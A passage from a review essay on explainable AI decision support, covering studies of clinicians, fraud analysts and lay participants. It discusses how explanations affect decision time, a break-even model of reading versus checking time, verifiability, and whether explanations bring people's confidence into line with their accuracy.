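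The geneticists also followed bad advice despite their lower confidence. One child had Kabuki syndrome, but the AI gave an 89.5% probability of a different condition, 22q11.2 deletion syndrome. The heatmap highlighted the eyebrows, which can be a sign of Kabuki syndrome. Geneticists who saw it were less confident than those who saw only the probabilities, yet their accuracy on this face fell further. The AI was right about another child, who had Noonan syndrome, and the heatmap drew attention to the downward slant of the eyes, a classic sign. Accuracy and confidence both rose more among geneticists who saw this heatmap than among those who saw only the probabilities.

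Most of the geneticists did not like the explanations. Of those who commented on the tool, 9 of the 13 who had seen only probabilities called it helpful, compared with 3 of the 11 who had also seen reasons. More than a third gave the heatmaps the lowest rating for usefulness. Yet Ud Din and colleagues say that what seems to be the same study found high satisfaction, which is another reason to treat their count of positive results with caution.

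Explanations can also leave doctors trusting a system less. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* compared an AI with the Centor score, a short checklist that doctors already use for sore throats. Average trust was 4.62 when the AI showed how much each feature had contributed and 4.95 with the checklist (p = 0.019). Doctors may have trusted the checklist more because they already knew it. These scores measure trust in the system, not doctors' confidence in their own judgments.

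### Experts and less experienced doctors

The clinical studies contain limited support for two views about which doctors benefit most from explanations. One is that less experienced doctors do, because they have more to learn from them. The other is that experts do, because they are better at telling good reasons from bad ones.

In the first melanoma experiment, clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy, the technique of examining skin under magnification, tended to gain more accuracy when the AI gave reasons for its diagnosis, though the correlation was weak (0.20, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.37). Clinicians who rarely used dermoscopy had the highest accuracy when they saw only the AI's diagnosis, and lost the most when they also saw its reasons. Chanda and colleagues conclude that experienced clinicians benefit most from explained AI and inexperienced ones from plain AI. But a group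 that scores highest in one round partly through luck will tend to score lower in the next, whatever changes between rounds, so the drop is weak evidence that explanations make inexperienced clinicians less accurate.

The eye-tracking study found no such pattern. Among 61 dermatologists, the correlation between experience and the gain from reasons was −0.08 (p = 0.55). The first study measured experience by asking how often clinicians used dermoscopy and whether they took part in scientific work on it, while the eye-tracking study counted years in dermatology. Someone can spend 20 years as a dermatologist without using dermoscopy much, so both results could be right, but it is at least as likely that the first correlation was a fluke.

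Gaube and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. Only the physicians who were not radiologists gained significantly from the marks, and with the marks they did about as well as the radiologists. However, the radiologists' gain was only about two percentage points smaller, and a rough calculation from the published p-values suggests that the difference could easily be due to chance. The marks also seemed to help radiologists considerably on the hardest X-ray, so how difficult a doctor finds the case may matter more than their job title. The sleep technicians with less experience also seemed to gain more from explanations, but there were only four of them.

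Differences in the form of the explanation may account for some of the disagreement. A mark on an X-ray helps any physician who might otherwise look in the wrong place. The melanoma explanations used specialist terms such as "polymorphous vessels", and a doctor has to know what these look like to check whether the AI is right. Chanda and colleagues similarly say that clinicians familiar with their system's vocabulary benefited disproportionately. This is still a guess, because none of these studies gave the same doctors both kinds of explanation.

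Expertise had a much clearer effect on confidence itself. Radiologists were 0.72 points surer of their X-ray diagnoses than the other physicians, a difference about twelve times the estimated effect of the marks. None of the studies gives good evidence that explanations raise experts' confidence more than beginners', or the reverse.

Experienced doctors also look at images more efficiently. In the recordings from the dedicated eye-tracker, dermatologists with more years of practice rested their eyes on fewer spots per photograph, with a strong correlation of −0.78 when the AI gave only a diagnosis and −0.61 when it also gave reasons. The correlation may have been weaker with reasons because everyone had the same extra material to look at, but with 23 dermatologists the difference could be chance. In the breast ultrasound experiment, older clinicians reported less mental effort and stress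 than younger ones.

### Seconds per image

The first melanoma experiment can't show whether explanations save time compared with unaided work. The researchers timed each photograph, since they excluded any that took less than seven seconds, but the unaided phase included extra work. The clinicians had to choose features from a list and draw them on the photograph. The researchers told them to allow up to 30 minutes for this phase and 10 to 12 minutes for the next, which had no drawing. The clinicians could also pause and come back later.

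The eye-tracking study measures reading time indirectly, through fixations, the brief rests the eyes make between jumps. On the dedicated tracker, dermatologists made about 20 fixations per photograph when the AI gave only a diagnosis and 23 when it also gave reasons. A fixation lasted 0.31 seconds on average, so the reasons increased looking time by roughly one second, from about six seconds to about seven. This excludes any time spent entering the answer. The dermatologists always saw the reasons at the second viewing, when they would probably be quicker, so the true increase could be somewhat higher.

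Disagreeing with the AI was associated with a larger increase in eye fixations than seeing its explanations was. Across both kinds of eye-tracker, dermatologists who saw only the diagnosis made 14.2 fixations when they agreed with it and 19.6 when they disagreed. Adding explanations raised these figures to 16.7 and 22.7. The gap between agreement and disagreement stayed about as wide, though it should have narrowed if clear explanations let doctors settle disagreements quickly. Some of the gap must come from the lesions themselves, because doctors are more likely to disagree with the AI about difficult lesions, which they would look at for longer anyway.

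Rezaeian and colleagues timed clinicians at every stage of an experiment in which the AI's explanations became more detailed. The clinicians judged ten ultrasound images unaided, then ten at each of four further stages. They first saw the AI's diagnosis alone, then its probabilities, then the suspected location of the tumour, and finally the location with areas of high and low confidence marked. The researchers analysed the times by the AI's confidence rather than by stage, so their analysis doesn't show which details take time.

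When the AI gave its diagnosis a probability below 90%, clinicians took about 50% longer than they did at the stage without probabilities (p = 0.009). When the probability was 90% or more, they took about as long as they did at that stage. Rezaeian and colleagues interpret the extra time as a sign of caution. They may be right, but images that are hard for an AI are often hard for people too, so the clinicians might have spent longer on them even without seeing a probability.

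Showing the tumour's location also raised stress by 0.39 points on a five-point scale compared with showing the diagnosis alone (p = 0.015). None of the additions significantly changed how mentally demanding the clinicians found the task. The experiment's accuracy results are difficult to interpret because the larger of the two reported effects has a much weaker p-value, which suggests a mix-up in the published table. Ud Din and colleagues report that more detailed explanations lowered accuracy compared with the diagnosis alone, in a study of what appear to be the same 28 clinicians.

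Doctors who helped design the melanoma explanations rejected the usual coloured heatmap because it covered the lesion. They would have had to switch between two versions of the photograph, which they found tedious, so the researchers replaced the heatmap with a simple outline. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) reports interviews about explanations for cancer staging, the assessment of how far a cancer has spread. The most in-depth explanation inspired the strongest trust but also required more mental effort.

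The direct evidence on reading time in medicine therefore comes mostly from the sleep-scoring sessions, *Fool Me Once?* and Senoner and colleagues' experiment with radiologists. Together with the eye-tracking result, it suggests that a heatmap or outline that doctors can take in at a glance adds a second or less to reading time, whereas written reasons and charts that they have to study can add much more.

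### Explained AI in hospitals

All of these experiments took place outside routine care, so the doctors knew that no patient depended on their answers and no queue was waiting. Of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, only four took place during real or nearly real clinical work. In one, 45 emergency physicians received an AI's predictions and heatmaps while reading chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19. The AI was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. In another, at three medical centres, diagnoses improved significantly.

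Ud Din and colleagues searched for studies up to November 2025 and note the absence of randomised controlled trials, the usual standard of evidence for a new treatment. They grouped the results under six headings, which included trust, accuracy and usefulness but not speed. However, they list decision time among the measures that future studies should analyse. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues, whose review of healthcare studies was not limited to images, also note that most evaluations focus on understanding, trust and performance.

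Ud Din and colleagues' review leaves out AI for heart traces, brain-wave recordings and patient records, so a timed trial may exist in one of those areas. For medical images, hospitals have almost no evidence from routine practice about whether explanations will slow their doctors down. Unchanged diagnoses, like those of the emergency physicians, don't show whether explanations took up time, because a doctor who keeps their original diagnosis may have ignored the heatmap or spent time studying it for no visible benefit.

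## Why do explanations take time, and when can they save it?

Explanations made the Snapchat moderators faster, but slowed most of the fraud analysts' and sleep scorers' work compared with unexplained advice. A simple breakdown of how people spend time on a task can explain both results.

### The break-even conditions

Write J for the time a person needs to judge a case alone, S for the time the AI's advice saves, R for the time spent reading the explanation, and C for the checking that the explanation spares. The average decision times are then

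unaided work = J

opaque assistance = J − S

transparent assistance = J − S + R − C.

Transparent assistance is faster than unaided work if the time spent reading the explanation (R) is less than the time saved by the advice (S) and the explanation (C) together, or R < S + C. It is faster than opaque assistance only if the explanation saves more time than it takes to read, or R < C. The second condition is harder to meet when the advice saves time, and the first is harder to meet when the advice slows people down, as it did slightly in Holm and colleagues' sleep-staging experiment.

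In the invented fraud example used earlier, the analyst takes 60 seconds unaided and 40 with the score, a saving of 20 seconds. If reading the reasons takes 12 seconds but spares 4 seconds of checking, the total is 60 − 20 + 12 − 4 = 48 seconds. This is faster than working unaided, because the 12 seconds of reading are less than the 24 seconds saved, but it is 8 seconds slower than using the score alone.

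An explanation probably saves more checking on some cases than on others. Suppose it saves 30 seconds when it settles whether a payment is fraudulent, and nothing otherwise. To take no longer on average than the score alone, it would have to settle 12/30 of the payments, or two in five. If it saves an average of 4 seconds, it settles only about two in fifteen.

An explanation also can't save more checking time than the person would have spent without it. The analyst spends 40 seconds on a payment with the score alone, so an explanation that takes longer than that to read can't save time. For someone who would have accepted the score at a glance, reading the explanation only adds time.

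Speed depends partly on when the advice appears. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), people were faster when they saw the AI's advice before making their own decision than when they saw it afterwards, with or without time pressure.

Comparing opaque with transparent assistance measures only R − C. The fraud analysts' lists of random inputs come closer to measuring R, because a random list can't help anyone decide what to check. Those lists added about as much time as most of the real ones, which suggests that the real lists saved the analysts almost no checking.

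### Reading time and format

Another way to get close to R is a two-step experiment, in which people decide alone before they see the advice. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. People first chose using a table of grades, family background and tuition payments, then saw the AI's prediction and chose again. They had already judged the case by then, so an explanation could save them little checking.

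All three kinds of explanation were feature attributions, shown as red and green highlighting on the table, as a bar chart or as text. The last column shows what the estimates would mean for a second decision that takes 4 seconds without an explanation.

| Format | Time relative to no explanation | 95% interval | A 4-second decision becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighting | 1.9 times | 1.4 to 2.6 | 7.5 s |
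| Bar chart | 3.2 times | 2.1 to 4.9 | 12.7 s |
| Text | 4.0 times | 2.7 to 5.9 | 15.9 s |

Spillner and colleagues think much of the difference comes from the length and layout of the explanations. The highlighting appeared on a table people had just read, while people using the bar chart had to find the relevant features again. But the chart and text groups took part in a later round, with a different AI model and an attention test that removed 8.7% of participants. Removing careless people probably raised the average times in that round, so the true gap between highlighting and the other formats may be smaller.

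Highlighting added noticeable time in at least one experiment. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online marketplace to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Everyone worked under all five conditions, in varying order, and the AI was right 80% of the time.

| Average time per task | Tutors | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
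| No AI | 6.7 s | 7.2 s |
| AI's verdict only | 5.9 s | 6.9 s |
| Verdict and written reasons | 10.3 s | 11.9 s |
| Verdict and highlighting | 11.1 s | 12.6 s |
| Verdict, reasons and highlighting | 11.9 s | 12.1 s |

The verdict alone saved the tutors 0.8 seconds. Written reasons then added 4.5 seconds and highlighting added 5.2, so transparent assistance was slower than working unaided. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy. Explanations could save little time on this task, because tutors who saw only the verdict finished in under six seconds.

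Showing both explanations slowed the tutors by 6.0 seconds, less than the 9.7 seconds expected from adding the two separate delays. They may have read one explanation and glanced at the other, since both supported the same verdict. The times are less certain than the table suggests, because the published statistics imply that only 58 of the 95 participants remained in the main comparison of explanations after the researchers removed extreme times.

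Shortening an explanation can reduce the time it adds to a decision. *Less or More* (Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 44 people watched videos from head-mounted cameras and imagined wearing the camera. A simulated smartwatch suggested an action, such as opening a running playlist, which they accepted or dismissed. An explanation in ordinary sentences added 4.6 seconds to the decision, while a structured one that listed only the person's apparent goal, activity, location and the object they were using added 1.9 seconds. Participants found the structured version less effort to read, although some wanted the detail of the full sentences.

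People can also spend less time on explanations by not reading them in full. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, asked 34 people with programming experience to accept or reject proposed changes to computer code. Participants averaged 164 seconds per change when they saw only the AI's recommendation, 148 when they also saw its review comments, and 166 when they saw detailed explanations as well. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.57).

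The explanations may still have taken time to read. The comments averaged 320 words and the detailed explanations another 473. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, reading all of this would take over three minutes, longer than participants spent on the whole task, which included reading the code and typing a reason for the decision. Most of them must therefore have skimmed or skipped much of the text. Individual times also varied so widely that the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 20 seconds. An error in assigning tasks meant that some changes appeared more often with one kind of assistance than another, which could have hidden or created a difference.

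The time that explanations add also varied in other experiments. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), people predicted incomes or reoffending in about the same time with no AI, with plain AI and with explained AI (p = 0.12). They took 1.6 seconds longer on the income cases than on the reoffending cases, probably because the income cases listed more details about each person. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), two samples of people rated charts explaining an AI's output, with and without an added written explanation. The text raised the median time on a page by 6.4% in the main sample, but by 80% to 158%, depending on the scenario, in an earlier, smaller one. These times include filling in the ratings.

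Some experiments leave out part of the reading time. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations appeared word by word, and the researchers started timing only after the last word had appeared.

### Agreement and disagreement with the AI

People spend less time on advice that matches what they already think. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, people took 54% as long to make their second decision when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed. The estimate adjusts for differences between cases and for how long each person took over the first choice, so easy cases can't account for all of the difference. The dermatologists in the eye-tracking study also looked longer at photographs when they disagreed with the AI.

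The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, asking participants to choose the wrong answer to show that they were reading. The AI had agreed with everyone's first choice on that case, and 87% of participants missed the instruction. They may have read some of the explanation, but few can have read it closely.

Explanations still took time when the AI agreed with the person. Spillner and colleagues found no significant evidence that agreement changed how many times longer a decision took with each explanation format. If a decision without an explanation takes 4 seconds when the AI disagrees, it takes about 2.2 when the AI agrees. A text explanation would raise these times to about 16 and 9 seconds, adding about 12 seconds when the AI disagrees and 6.5 when it agrees. A person who often agrees with the AI should therefore lose less time to its explanations.

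Wang and colleagues tried to show explanations on the smartwatch only when people were likely to need them. The explanation appeared automatically when the AI had low confidence in its suggestion, and otherwise stayed hidden behind a button. This took 2.7 seconds longer than giving no explanation, so it was no faster than always showing the structured explanation. Some participants said the button made the watch more work to use. The AI's confidence is also an imperfect guide to whether the person will disagree with it, and people may most need an explanation when a confident suggestion looks wrong.

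### Answers that are cheap to check

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations help with a decision only to the extent that they let the person verify the AI's answer. They compare this to mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Finding a colouring may take an enormous search, but anyone can check a proposed one by looking at each link.

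If an AI says that a maze has a way out, a person can't confirm this without solving the maze. If the AI also draws a path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld point out that this check can confirm the AI's claim but can't disprove it, because another path may exist even if the one drawn crosses a wall.

Whether an explanation helps also depends on the question. Suppose a maze has three exits and the person must find the nearest. A path to one exit shows that the exit can be reached, but not that it is the nearest. Fok and Weld predict that an explanation showing only that path would fail, while one showing the shortest path to every exit would succeed, because the person could compare their lengths.

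Feature attributions seldom allow this kind of check, because they describe how the AI reached its answer rather than show that the answer is right. In Fok and Weld's example, a reader can confirm that Einstein was born in Ulm from a highlighted sentence stating this in a trusted source. Highlighted praise in a film review doesn't confirm that the review is favourable, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. Both explanations highlight text, so the format alone doesn't determine how much checking an explanation saves.

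An answer may be wrong even if its attribution looks plausible. If the attribution looks silly, the answer may still be right, so the person has to work through the case from the beginning and "no time is saved", as Fok and Weld note. Whether a payment is fraudulent also depends on facts unavailable to both the analyst and the AI, which limits what the analyst could verify from any explanation.

Fok and Weld support their claim with 29 results from earlier experiments. The person and AI together did better than either alone in all five results where the explanations let people verify the AI's advice, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, they also did better when the AI gave its advice and confidence scores without explanations, so it is unclear whether the explanations helped. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves and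 could see the results when they did so. The results also cover the quality of decisions, not their speed.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the risk of being wrong. They therefore expect an explanation to encourage checking when it makes checking much easier than solving the problem alone. They tested this in five maze experiments with 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, and the AI was right 80% of the time.

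Highlighted paths reduced over-reliance on the AI in large mazes, which took the most effort to solve alone, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. Written directions such as "left, up, right" worked less well than highlighted paths, although they contained the same steps. In the last experiment, people chose between a maze with only the AI's answer and a lower-paid one with an explanation. They gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted path than for a written one. Vasconcelos and colleagues didn't analyse decision times, but people apparently expected the highlighted path to save them enough effort to justify the lower pay.

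The studies of professionals fit this account fairly well. The Snapchat tags marked the words that broke the rule, so moderators could check them directly. When moderators were shown the text of the rule instead, they had to find the evidence themselves, and they saved no time. In a survey afterwards by Calabrese and colleagues, 60% of the moderators said they had used the tags consistently, compared with 8% for the rule text. The tags could help confirm that a post broke the rules, but not that an unmarked part of it was harmless. This was a small problem in the experiment, because 90% of the posts broke the rules. Most of the payments that fraud analysts review, by contrast, are genuine.

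The factory heatmaps also made answers easy to check, but workers who had them became more accurate without becoming measurably faster. Explanations that make checking easier therefore don't necessarily shorten decisions, because people can use the effort they save to check more carefully.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern when they asked 70 people to work out what change in its surroundings had stopped a simulated robot from making coffee. About half also saw pictures of what the robot had predicted, which they could compare with the actual scene. They found the cause 65% of the time, compared with 27% for those without the pictures, and took about as long per puzzle (3.55 minutes with the pictures and 3.68 without). That is about 5.5 minutes of work per correct answer with the pictures and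 14 without. This is only indirect evidence about decisions made with an AI's advice, because the task was to explain an AI's failure.

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people found errors in an AI's reasoning more accurately when they could step through it than when they read it as ordinary text. They were also faster on average, but the difference was not significant. The evidence that checkable explanations improve accuracy is stronger than the evidence that they save time. The main evidence of time savings among professionals is the Snapchat experiment, which used explanations written by people.

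### Practice and repeated use

Practice could reduce R, as people learn where to look and which parts of an explanation they can skip. But practice would also make them faster without explanations, so explanations might still add time. Suppose that over a month, the analyst's time falls from 40 to 30 seconds with the score alone and from 48 to 36 seconds with reasons. The analyst is now 12 seconds faster with reasons, but the reasons still add 6 seconds. Researchers would have to keep timing both kinds of assistance to find out whether the added time disappears.

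Evidence from single sessions is mixed. Some sleep scorers sped up after the first few explanations, while the fraud analysts were no faster in the last explanation conditions than in the first. The later tags appeared in the experiment, the more likely they were to give the Snapchat moderators a speed advantage (correlation 0.66), but this probably reflects practice with the unfamiliar posts more than with the tags.

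*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that most experiments on AI-assisted decisions last a single session, and that the longer ones mainly track trust and reliance. In *Missing Pieces* (2024), gig drivers used an AI scheduling aid on seven days over two weeks, but the researchers set out to measure trust, not speed. In *X-ToM* (2019), eight people used an AI with explanations over repeated sessions. Their reliance on it rose significantly only after two to five sessions, depending on which part of the AI's reasoning the researchers measured. If people need several sessions to learn how to use explanations, a one-hour experiment could exaggerate how much explanations slow them down in the long term.

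In *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026), physicians used an AI assistant for five days and rated how much time it saved them. Among the ten who completed every day, the ratings showed no trend over that time (p = 0.66). The study can't show whether explanations become quicker to use, because the group was small, physicians rated their own speed, and no version of the assistant lacked explanations. None of these longer studies timed decisions with and without explanations, so the effect of months of practice is unknown.

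### Less time, with or without checking

C can be large either because the explanation made checking quicker or because it persuaded the person not to check. Both reduce decision time, so the average time alone can't distinguish them.

An explanation can slow people down even when they use it properly. Suppose that accepting an AI's answer to a large maze takes 5 seconds, following its highlighted path takes 15, and solving the maze alone takes 120. If the AI is right 80% of the time, a person who checks every path and solves the maze when the path fails will take 15 + 0.2 × 120 = 39 seconds on average. This is much faster than working alone, but much slower than accepting every answer and getting one maze in five wrong. If the highlighted path leads someone to check answers they would otherwise have accepted, it adds an average of 34 seconds per maze but lets them catch the AI's mistakes,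 as intended. Designs that deliberately make people think before accepting advice, known as cognitive forcing, also tend to increase checking and slow people down.

A better test is to compare how long people take over right and wrong advice. People who check the advice should usually take longer when it is wrong, because they have to find the fault and then work out the answer. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports this comparison in a fact-checking experiment. People who read an AI's verdict and explanation took 1.01 minutes per claim, while people who were given ten Wikipedia passages instead took 2.53 minutes. The two groups were almost equally accurate, at 74% and 73%, compared with 59% for people who saw only the claim.

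Much of the time people saved by reading explanations instead of the passages seems to have come from trusting the explanation without checking it. Readers spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, and when the explanation was wrong, they judged only 35% of claims correctly. People with no help got 49% of those same claims right, and people with the passages got 54%.

Quick decisions are not always careless. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, people were right on 75% of the final decisions they made in under two seconds and on 67% of those that took more than twenty. Easy cases probably account for much of that difference, since people can answer them quickly and correctly without reading the reasons. We can't tell from Gao and colleagues' code-review times whether people checked the AI's recommendations, because the recommendations matched the project's real decisions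 on all nine changes. A reviewer who always agreed without reading anything would have seemed both fast and accurate.

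## Do explanations bring people's confidence into line with their accuracy?

A quick decision does little harm if the person knows how likely it is to be wrong, because they can then spend their time on the doubtful cases or pass them to somebody else. An explanation could help by making people surer of their right decisions or less sure of their wrong ones. Explanations made the fraud analysts surer and doctors at most slightly surer, but the ratings in those studies couldn't show whether people had become too sure.

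### Confidence in all three conditions

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues divided 300 people into groups that worked unaided, with an AI's predictions, or with predictions and explanations. Each person judged 50 cases. Half of the participants guessed whether someone had a high income, and half guessed whether a defendant had reoffended within two years. The explanations were rules called anchors, which name a few details of a case that are enough to determine the AI's prediction regardless of the rest. People rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after each decision.

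People were slightly more confident with predictions than without (p < 0.03), but the three conditions accounted for only 2% of the variation in average confidence ratings. People who saw explanations were not significantly more confident than people who saw predictions alone or people who worked unaided.

On the income cases, where the AI was right about 84% of the time, its predictions made people more accurate, and adding the rules made no significant further difference (p = 0.28). On the reoffending cases, where the AI was right about 69% of the time and unaided people 63.7%, neither kind of assistance improved accuracy. Decision times didn't differ significantly between the conditions, although people who took longer over the income cases tended to be more accurate, by about one percentage point for each extra second.

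People did have some sense of when they were right. Alufaisan and colleagues calculated each person's accuracy at each confidence rating they had used, and found a correlation of 0.48 within individuals. They describe this as fairly good calibration, but it measures sensitivity, meaning whether accuracy rises with confidence. Someone who was right on 55% of the decisions they rated 3 and 65% of those they rated 5 (full confidence) would contribute to this positive correlation despite being much too confident. The figure also combines all three conditions, so it doesn't show whether explanations made people better at recognising their mistakes.

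Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, found no effect on confidence. They asked 48 people in the United States to grant or deny parole, and everyone worked under all three conditions in varying order. Average confidence was 16.60 unaided, 16.36 with the AI's recommendation and 16.46 with an explanation as well. These differences are much smaller than the standard deviation of about 2.4. Accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions.

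This was a weak test of explanations, though. The researchers set the AI's recommendations to be right exactly half the time, so the recommendations contained no useful information. The explanations showed how biased the AI supposedly was against one ethnic group, using randomly generated figures, and gave no reasons for a recommendation. Participants had no good reason to become more or less confident in their decisions, and on average their confidence didn't change.

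### Surer but no more accurate

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues had 27 master's students answer each visual puzzle three times, first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and finally after seeing an explanation, which was either a heat map or a short text. The students rated their confidence from 1 to 5 each time.

| | Alone | With the AI's answer | With an explanation too |
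|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer raised people's accuracy by almost 13 points and barely changed their confidence. Adding an explanation then raised their confidence (p = 0.010) but not their accuracy (p = 0.96).

Explanations therefore matched the students' confidence to their accuracy less well than opaque assistance did, though the match may still have been better than when they worked unaided. Unaided, they got little more than a third of the puzzles right but rated their confidence about two-thirds of the way up the scale. If a rating of 1 is treated as 0% and a 5 as 100%, the students would be overconfident by about 30 points unaided, 15 with the AI's answer, and 21 with both the answer and the explanation. This conversion is rough, so only the order of these figures means much.

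The explanations may not have caused all of the rise in confidence. As in the melanoma experiment, people may have become surer from going over the same problem again, and no group did that without seeing an explanation.

Overconfidence matters in practice because confidence affects whether people take advice. When a student's first answer differed from the AI's, the least confident students switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time, compared with 36% for the most confident. The confident students' reluctance to switch makes sense only if they were right more often.

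### Less sure and better calibrated

Making overconfident people less sure of themselves could therefore be useful, and explanations can apparently do this. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, Von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) asked 149 German estate agents to estimate the asking prices of four flats from eight details, such as living space and year of construction. An estimate counted as correct if it was within 10% of the real asking price, and the ten agents with the most correct answers each won €50. For each flat, the agents chose whether to use their own estimate or hand the decision to an AI, without seeing the AI's estimate first.

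All the agents first saw the AI's estimates for three example flats. Some agents, chosen at random, also saw SHAP charts of how its estimates rose or fell with each of the eight details. The agents then said what percentage of their own estimates they expected to get right.

Agents who hadn't seen the charts expected to get 54.2% right and got 10.8%. Those who had seen them expected 43.7% and got 14.4%. Overconfidence fell from 43.3 points to 29.3 (p < 0.01). About three-quarters of that improvement came from lower expectations and the rest from a small rise in accuracy, which could easily be chance (p = 0.22).

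The charts had no significant effect on how accurate the agents thought the AI was, so the agents hadn't simply decided that flats were hard for anyone to price. They also don't seem to have learned to price flats better. Each agent had to decide whether to hand over one flat before seeing any of its details, and among those who kept it, agents who had seen the charts made errors about as large as those who hadn't.

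The charts did change how often agents handed over the decision, from 41% of flats to 54%. The average error in the final prices fell from about €335,000 to €184,000. If the agents had handed over more flats without choosing them any better, the error would have fallen only to about €290,000. They therefore seem to have become better at choosing which flats to keep, though a few very expensive flats could distort averages this large. The AI alone would have been off by about €114,000 on average, so agents with no confidence in their own judgement who handed over every flat would have done better still.

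In the second experiment, 152 finance and insurance workers predicted whether borrowers had repaid 30 loans. The researchers had recruited 200 participants but excluded those who were inattentive. Overconfidence fell from 11.8 points to 4.2 (p = 0.018), again mainly because people were less confident.

This time people also rated their chances of being right on each loan. The researchers had already tested other people on the same loans without AI, so they knew which ones were hard.

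| | Accuracy of people tested earlier without AI | Confidence without explanation | Confidence with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard loans | 46.2% | 67.5% | 61.0% |
| Easy loans | 80.5% | 69.8% | 66.2% |

On the hard loans, the explanation cut overconfidence from about 21 points to 15. On the easy loans, people were already underconfident, and the explanation increased their underconfidence from about 11 points to 14. Von Zahn and colleagues warn that people who lose confidence in this way may hand over work they do well.

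With the explanation, people were 5.2 points more confident on easy loans than on hard ones, up slightly from 2.3 points without it. But the gap in accuracy was 34 points, so people still had very little idea which loans they were likely to get wrong.

So most of the effect was a general loss of confidence, and whether that helps depends on how hard the work is. In this experiment, 70% of the loans were hard. If more than about 64% had been easy, the same changes would have moved people's confidence further from their accuracy on average.

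### The effect of surprise

Von Zahn and colleagues think the explanations worked by showing people that the AI reasoned differently from them. Someone who learns that the AI gives a lot of weight to a detail they had ignored may start to doubt their own method. In the loan experiment, participants rated from 1 to 7 how similar the AI's approach was to theirs. Among participants who saw the explanation, those who gave a 6 or 7 kept roughly the same confidence, while those who gave a lower rating became less confident and better calibrated.

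Von Zahn and colleagues wrote in an earlier working paper that the effects "only occur" when people discover such a difference, but in the published article they say "primarily", which is safer. They compared both subgroups with everyone who had seen no explanation, not with people who had given similar ratings. People who are sure of themselves may also be more inclined to say that a sophisticated AI thinks as they do. If so, the results would look much the same even if the explanation had lowered everyone's confidence equally.

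### Why the results point in opposite directions

The students rated their confidence in an answer they had just given, which may have been the AI's, while the estate agents rated how well they would do by themselves. The same explanation could raise one rating and lower the other, and both changes could be correct.

Suppose a fraud analyst expects to be right on 75% of payments. She reads how the model works and finds that it relies on the time since the card's last payment, which she has mostly ignored. She might now expect to be right only 65% of the time alone, but 85% of the time with the model's advice. A researcher who asked for only one of these estimates would conclude that explanations either lower or raise people's confidence, depending on which one they asked for.

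Whether people can see the AI's answer probably also matters. An explanation shown with an answer can persuade people that the answer is right even when it is wrong. The agents' charts didn't point to any particular price, so they gave the agents no reason to feel surer of one.

The AI often disagreed with the students, so contradiction alone can't be enough to lower confidence. But the students saw the explanation after the AI's answer, and by then many had switched to that answer, so the explanation supported what they now believed. The estate agents and finance workers saw their explanations before committing to an answer, which may be a better time to notice a gap in one's own reasoning.

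Average confidence can also hide rises in some cases and falls in others. The rules in Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment may have made people surer when they agreed with the AI and less sure when they didn't, but the researchers compared only average ratings. The geneticists in Sümer and colleagues' experiment showed a hint of this pattern, though it may well have been chance.

Finally, people in both of von Zahn and colleagues' experiments started out overconfident, so almost anything that lowered their confidence would have brought it closer to their accuracy on average. The fraud analysts may have started out too cautious, so an explanation that lowered their confidence could have led them to pass on more payments unnecessarily.

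This account is plausible, but none of these experiments separately varied the timing of the question, the visibility of the answer and the content of the explanation. A better experiment would give everyone the same explanation, hide the AI's answer from half of them, and ask everyone how likely their answer is to be right and how likely they would have been to get it right alone.

### Showing how sure the AI is

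Some researchers would rather show people the AI's confidence than its reasons. Many models produce a probability with each prediction. If those probabilities are well calibrated, people can see directly from them which advice to doubt, and reading them takes only a moment.

Much of the later work builds on *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), in which 72 people predicted whether others earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants were right about 65% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people.

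As intended, seeing the AI's confidence score made people follow it more often when the score was above 80%. Seeing a low score made little difference. Without scores, people followed the AI about equally often whether it was confident or not. This held even when people had to decide whether to use the AI's prediction without seeing it.

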